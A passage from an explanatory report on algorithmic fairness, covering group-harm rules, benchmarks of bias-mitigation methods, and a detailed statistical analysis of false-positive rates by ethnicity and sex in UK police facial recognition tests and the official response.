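relative improvement = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

The baseline is a simple default, such as predicting the most common outcome for everyone. A score of 0% means the model is only as good as the baseline for that group, and 100% means it is as good as a model built for that group alone. The rule picks the model whose lowest group score is highest. No group can end up worse off than under the baseline, because the baseline scores 0% for every group and would be chosen over any model that scores below 0% for any group.

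Han and colleagues illustrate the rule by predicting the incomes of workers in North Dakota from their age. Age predicts income much better among non-white workers, and predictions for them could improve about ten times as much as predictions for white workers. A rule that minimised the largest shortfall from each group's best possible result gave non-white workers a relative improvement of 82% and white workers −74%, which means its predictions for white workers were worse than predicting the average. The relative-improvement rule gave both groups 57%.

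The protection is limited because the baseline is a constant guess. A new model could beat that baseline and still be much worse for a group than the model already in use.

Both rules are also normally applied to overall error, so they may not reduce wrong flags. In the example, a single threshold of 50% gives each group the fewest errors its scores allow. Both rules would permit that threshold, which leaves the false-positive rates at 12% and 4%. Someone mainly concerned about wrong flags still needs a limit on the false-positive rate.

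These comparisons assume that decisions do not change the people a system assesses. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) drops that assumption for lending, where repaying a loan can raise a borrower's credit score and defaulting can lower it. It compares a rule that equalises the groups' burdens with one that reduces the burden on the worse-off group. The first rule can lower the better-off group's acceptance rate, while the second never lowers any group's acceptance rate.

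Over time, either rule can cost the lender less than a policy that gives fairness little weight. The worst-group rule does so if borderline applicants in the disadvantaged group later cost the lender less after receiving a loan than after being rejected. For the equalising rule, the lender's gain from that group must also outweigh its loss from the other. The lender can gain even when applicants are harmed. If bad loans damage people's credit, the lender can predict their defaults more accurately.

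### Tests of methods meant to harm no group

A stricter test requires a fairness method to do at least as well for every group as a good ordinary model. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, applied this test to 13 methods on seven image datasets. They first tuned the ordinary model carefully, because a poorly tuned one would be easy to beat. The table shows how often five of the methods passed on data not used to train or select the models.

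| Method | How it works | Datasets on which it passed |
|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | Trains on randomly altered copies of the images | 7 of 7 |
| FSCL | Teaches the model to represent images with the same label alike in every group | 4 of 7 |
| GroupDRO | Minimises the worst-served group's error | 1 of 7 |
| Decoupled classifiers | Trains a separate classifier for each group | 1 of 7 |
| GapReg | Penalises differences between groups during training | 0 of 7 |

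GapReg came closer to equalised odds than the ordinary model on six of the seven datasets, but it never passed the test. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn about this pattern. On five datasets, GroupDRO left the worst-served group worse off than the ordinary model did, which is more surprising because the method is designed to help that group.

RandAugment was the most successful method, although it was not designed for fairness. It improved the models overall, but the performance gap between groups grew on five of the seven datasets. Tan and colleagues recommend it for improving both fairness and accuracy, which overstates its effect on fairness if fairness means a smaller gap.

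A method can also pass during development and fail later. Tan and colleagues found that a method called DFR passed on all seven datasets when they used the validation data, the records used to choose between versions of a model, but on only two when they used the test data.

Two papers from 2025 report better results for their own methods. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* found that its method, FairSDE, was the only one tested that consistently avoided harm on medical and face images. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* presents a method that forms its own groups without demographic labels, and reports that the method harmed no group on any dataset tested. Independent tests would be more convincing, because many earlier methods failed when Tan and colleagues compared them with a well-tuned model.

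All this research defines harm mostly by accuracy or similar measures of overall performance. A model can become more accurate for a group while wrongly flagging more of its members, so it can pass a test based on these measures even if a group's FPR has risen.

### Adjusting a system bought from a vendor

An organisation that buys a system usually can't retrain it, so adjusting the outputs is often its only option. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such adjustments on a model that predicts which students at an Ontario college will complete their programmes. They could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they built their own from the college's records and measured the results on 42,138 students.

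In the study, a positive prediction means that the system predicts the student will succeed. A false positive is therefore a struggling student whom the system leaves off the advisers' list, and the FPR is the share of struggling students it misses.

| Method | FPR, women | FPR, men | Gap | Successful women put on the list | Successful men put on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 56.1% | 40.6% | 15.5 points | 3% | 7% |
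| MBS, which reverses selected predictions | 83.7% | 73.4% | 10.3 points | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| GBCP, which sets a threshold for each group | 12.1% | 11.8% | 0.3 points | 41% | 37% |

MBS narrowed the gap by a third, but the system then missed most of the struggling students of both sexes. GBCP almost eliminated the gap and missed far fewer struggling students. It did so by putting about half of all students on the list, but the college's advisers can handle only 8% to 25% of students.

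As McConvey and colleagues implemented them, two of the methods also treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for them more often than for domestic students. One of these methods raised the FPR for international students from 56% to 77% and left the rate for domestic students at 44%, so the gap grew from 12.5 to 33.5 percentage points.

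## Group false-positive rates in deployed systems

Like COMPAS, police facial recognition in the UK has published error rates. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, has tested several of the algorithms that police forces use or plan to use. Two of its reports give false-positive rates (FPRs) by ethnicity and sex at a range of decision thresholds, which shows how the gap between groups changes with the threshold.

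### Searching for a face among custody photographs

Detectives can search the Police National Database to try to identify a burglar from a doorbell-camera picture. The database holds about 19 million photographs of people in police custody. An algorithm made by Cognitec gives each photograph a similarity score and returns the best matches above a threshold. A trained operator looks through these candidates, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports around 25,000 searches a month.

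The trait here is having a photograph in the database. A false positive occurs when a search for someone who is not in the database returns a candidate, and the FPR is the share of searches for such people that return a candidate. A missed case occurs when a search for someone who is in the database does not return their photograph.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used pictures of 401 volunteers, including 168 white, 111 Black and 98 Asian people. Most of the volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras, and the rest from the police cadets. The pictures were police-style portraits, phone and camera snaps, and selfies, about ten per person. The laboratory searched for matches in a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with about 30,000 for each combination of the three ethnic groups and two sexes. The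 database also held a portrait of the volunteer in 3,513 searches, but not in the other 3,914.

### Wrong matches by ethnicity and sex

| FPR by threshold | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| Black | 0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| White men | 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
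| Asian men | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Gap, Black minus white (points) | 0 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 21.3 | 39.4 |
| Ratio, Black to white | undefined | undefined | about 140 | 9.9 | 4.4 |
| Missed cases, everyone | 8.1% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

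Lowering the algorithm's threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 makes the difference between the groups' false-positive rates seven times as large but reduces their ratio from about 140 to 4.4. Someone who judged fairness by the ratio would therefore prefer the lower threshold, even though half of the searches for Black people outside the database return a wrong candidate at that threshold.

The ratio at 0.8 is also fragile. The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04 points, which is possible only if nearly all the wrong matches came from one volunteer. The gap is better supported. The Black rate of 5.5% has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 2.5 to 8.4 points. That standard error accounts for each person supplying several pictures. Treating the roughly 1,080 searches for Black volunteers as independent would have given only 0.7 points.

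Comparing only ethnic groups hides large differences by sex and age. At a threshold of 0.8, the false-positive rate is 9.9% for Black women but 0.4% for Black men, which is lower than the rate for Asian people of either sex. The rate is 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

Press reports put the rate for Black women at almost 100 times the rate for white women. That matches 9.9% divided by 0.1%, but a rounded 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 66 to 200. A ratio is even harder to interpret without the underlying rates. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells such software, cites research on a leading algorithm whose false-positive rate among West African women older than 65 was 358 times as high as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. The women's rate would be about one in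 2,800 if the men's were one in a million, but over a third if the men's were one in a thousand.

### What a higher threshold removes

On the test pictures, a threshold of 0.8 finds the right person in 990 of every 1,000 searches for people who are in the database, and returns wrong candidates in 27 of every 1,000 searches for people who are not. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes 25 of those 27 wrong results but loses 16 correct ones. Raising it to 0.9 removes the last two wrong results and loses another 55 correct ones.

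At a setting of 0.9, the Predictive Equality difference is exactly zero, but the algorithm misses 2% of the Asian volunteers, 9% of the white volunteers and 13% of the Black volunteers (17% of the Black men). At 0.85, the miss rates for Black and white volunteers are nearly equal, at 3.2% and 3.1%, and the gap in false-positive rates is 0.6 percentage points. On these pictures 0.85 looks like the better setting, though 0.9 scores better on a metric that covers only false positives.

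Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads". Council documents show that the share of searches with a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

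That fall is much steeper than any in the test, where even a threshold of 0.9 found 92% of the people in the database. One likely reason is that real pictures are often blurred or badly lit, so correct matches score lower and a high threshold discards them. Another is that many of the earlier matches may have been wrong, in which case forces lost little when those matches disappeared. The percentages count searches that returned any candidate, right or wrong, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. The council could have checked by following up a sample of the discarded matches.

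The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which threshold was in use, but the Home Office stated that at the operational setting the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. The laboratory measured 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.8, so the setting was probably about 0.8 or lower, or the Home Office figure describes searches with no threshold. The department also wrote that the algorithm was more likely to return wrong candidates from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". At 0.8, one in ten searches for Black women who were not in the test database returned a wrong candidate.

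### Why the rates in use may differ

The test rates do not apply directly to the police database, which holds 19 million photographs, over 100 times the number in the test. Searching more photographs gives more chances of finding a lookalike, so false positives should be much more common in real use at the same threshold.

The gap between groups could also change. Most wrong candidates share the ethnicity and sex of the person in the picture, so a group's rate depends partly on how many of its members are in the database. The test database was balanced, but in the arrest figures that the laboratory used, white men accounted for 69% of arrests and Black women for 1%. If the police photographs followed those proportions, about 13 million would show white men, over 400 times as many as in the test, and about 190,000 would show Black women, six times as many. That would raise the rate for white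 men far more than for Black women.

### Who a wrong match affects

In most of the systems discussed so far, a wrong flag harms the person the system assesses. Here, the unknown person in the picture loses nothing from a wrong match, but someone in the database may become a suspect.

The laboratory therefore also estimated who would appear as the top candidate when the person searched for was not in the database. This table uses the arrest figures to approximate the people police search for.

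| Group | Share of searches | Share of wrong top candidates, no threshold | Share of wrong top candidates, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |

Black women are the subject of 1% of searches but make up 9% of the wrong top candidates with a threshold of 0.7. Without a threshold, they would make up 4%. The threshold still reduces the number of wrong results for every group, because only 13% of these searches return anyone when it is applied.

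Counting by photograph gives a different answer, with each white man's photograph wrongly matched about three times as often as each Black woman's. The test database held about as many photographs of one group as of the other, but police would search for so many more white men that this outweighs the algorithm's much lower error rate for them. Asian men would face about the same risk per photograph as white men, even though police search for them a tenth as often. The National Physical Laboratory concludes that the mix of people searched for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. That is true of who ends up on the lists, but it does not excuse the algorithm's bias, which still makes wrong matches more likely for some groups in each search.

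### How the Home Office and police responded

The Home Office had the first findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026), but did not publish the report until December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the problem only the week before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

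In response, the department bought a new algorithm, police reissued the training on checking matches by eye, and ministers asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to investigate. In the meantime, police relied on the human checks, which can stop a wrong candidate from becoming a suspect. The test did not measure how well these checks work. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a wrong match.

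The inspectors reported in November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises press coverage of their findings. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match was a lead rather than evidence, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on matches. Some users had also searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several faces, which the laboratory's test did not cover.

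According to CaraComp, the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 14% under the stricter threshold of 2024. This suggests that forces had not gone back to that threshold, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same searches.

In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government promises a law with specific powers and duties for police who use facial recognition, and an independent body that can enforce standards.

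### Live facial recognition

Live facial recognition systems compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find, and alert officers to possible matches. A false positive is an alert for someone who is not on the list. Here, the person being assessed bears the harm. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, is suing the Metropolitan Police after its cameras wrongly identified him and officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

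The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in summer 2022. The same 401 volunteers had walked past the cameras among the crowd, about ten times each. The laboratory ran the video through the Corsight algorithm against a watchlist of 180,000 custody photographs, with and without the volunteers' portraits.

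| Threshold | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, white | 0.12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FPR, Asian | 0.71% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0% | 0% |
| FPR, Black | 3.52% | 1.71% | 0.54% | 0.18% | 0% |
| FPR, Black women | 5.02% | 2.67% | 0.83% | 0.33% | 0% |
| Gap, Black minus white (points) | 3.40 | 1.71 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Missed cases, everyone | 6.2% | 8.3% | 10.7% | 13.3% | 16.9% |
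| Number of false alerts | 48 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

*Thresholds for different algorithms are on different scales.*

At a threshold of 45, the false-positive rate for Black volunteers is 29 times the rate for white volunteers. At 50, the ratio is undefined because no white volunteer set off a false alert, but the gap is still 1.7 percentage points and statistically significant.

At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, there were too few false alerts to support the laboratory's conclusion that the algorithm is equitable. The laboratory based this conclusion on the lack of statistically significant differences between groups. But the seven false alerts came from three people, two of them Black and one Asian, and according to the report, the number is too low to reveal a difference. The standard error of the false-positive rate for Black people is 0.46 percentage points, nearly as large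 as the rate itself.

The laboratory's second, more useful test is whether a difference is large enough to matter. Under College of Policing guidance, fewer than 1 in 1,000 people who are not on the watchlist should normally set off an alert, and the laboratory checks whether the worst-affected group meets that limit. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend this kind of ceiling on each group's rate instead of equal rates.

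Whether a group meets the ceiling depends on the length of the watchlist, because the false-positive rate is roughly proportional to that length. At a threshold of 50, the expected rate for Black women is about 1 in 375 with 18,000 photographs, which exceeds the ceiling, and about 1 in 3,700 with 1,800, which is within it. The shorter list makes the difference between groups' rates ten times smaller but leaves their ratio unchanged. At the commonly used threshold of 55 with 18,000 photographs, the expected rate for Black women is about 1 in 1,200. This is only just within the ceiling, and the estimate is based on one woman's alerts.

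Even these small rates can produce several false alerts in a large crowd. The laboratory estimates that 38,000 people passed the cameras on Oxford Street on one test day. With 18,000 photographs and a threshold of 55, the overall false-positive rate is about 1 in 5,700, so the system would have produced around seven false alerts that day. A system that only just met the 1-in-1,000 limit would have produced 38.

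At 55, Black men had the highest true-positive rate (94%) and white men the lowest (86%). Part of that difference may come from the test conditions rather than the algorithm. The rate varied from 84% to 93% between test days, and more Black volunteers took part on the day with the highest rate than on any other.

Black women have the highest false-positive rate in both the Cognitec and the Corsight tests. The two results are not independent, because the laboratory used the same 60 Black women both times, and a few of them may closely resemble someone in the photographs. An earlier test of a third company's algorithm, NEC's NeoFace, also used these volunteers. In that test, the laboratory found no significant difference between groups at a threshold of 0.6, as Computer Weekly reported. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that at 0.58 and 0.56, false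 positives became more common and more of them involved Black people.

Essex Police stopped using live facial recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias (ICO, *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026).

### Three gaps of zero

Each of the three algorithms in this table has a setting at which the laboratory recorded no false positives in any group. The Predictive Equality difference is zero in all three rows, but the share of missed cases ranges from none to one in six.

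| Algorithm and threshold | FPR, every group | Gap | Missed cases | Range of miss rates across ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.9 | 0% | 0 | 8% | 2% to 13% |
| Corsight, 63 | 0% | 0 | 17% | 15% to 19% |
| Idemia, 3052 to 3981 | 0% | 0 | 0% | None |

Corsight had the harder task of recognising people walking down a street, some of them in sunglasses and sunhats. The Cognitec and Idemia results are easier to compare with each other, because both algorithms search still pictures.

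The Home Office chose Idemia's algorithm for a new national search service. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that it made no errors for any group across that range of thresholds. On the test pictures, every correct match scored higher than every wrong one, so a threshold between them produced neither false positives nor false negatives. With Cognitec's algorithm the scores overlap, so police could close the gap in false-positive rates between groups only by missing more of the people they were looking for, a tradeoff that Idemia's more accurate algorithm avoided.

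A perfect score in a test of this size does not show that the system makes no errors. If the laboratory ran about as many searches for Black women as in the Cognitec test, roughly 590, then a true false-positive rate of 0.5% would produce no false positives about one time in twenty. The uncertainty is even greater because the pictures came from only about 60 women. A database of 19 million photographs also contains many more possible lookalikes. In its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the Home Office commits to monitoring accuracy and differences between groups once the service is running. That will be harder than the test because police often never learn whether the person in a picture was in the database.
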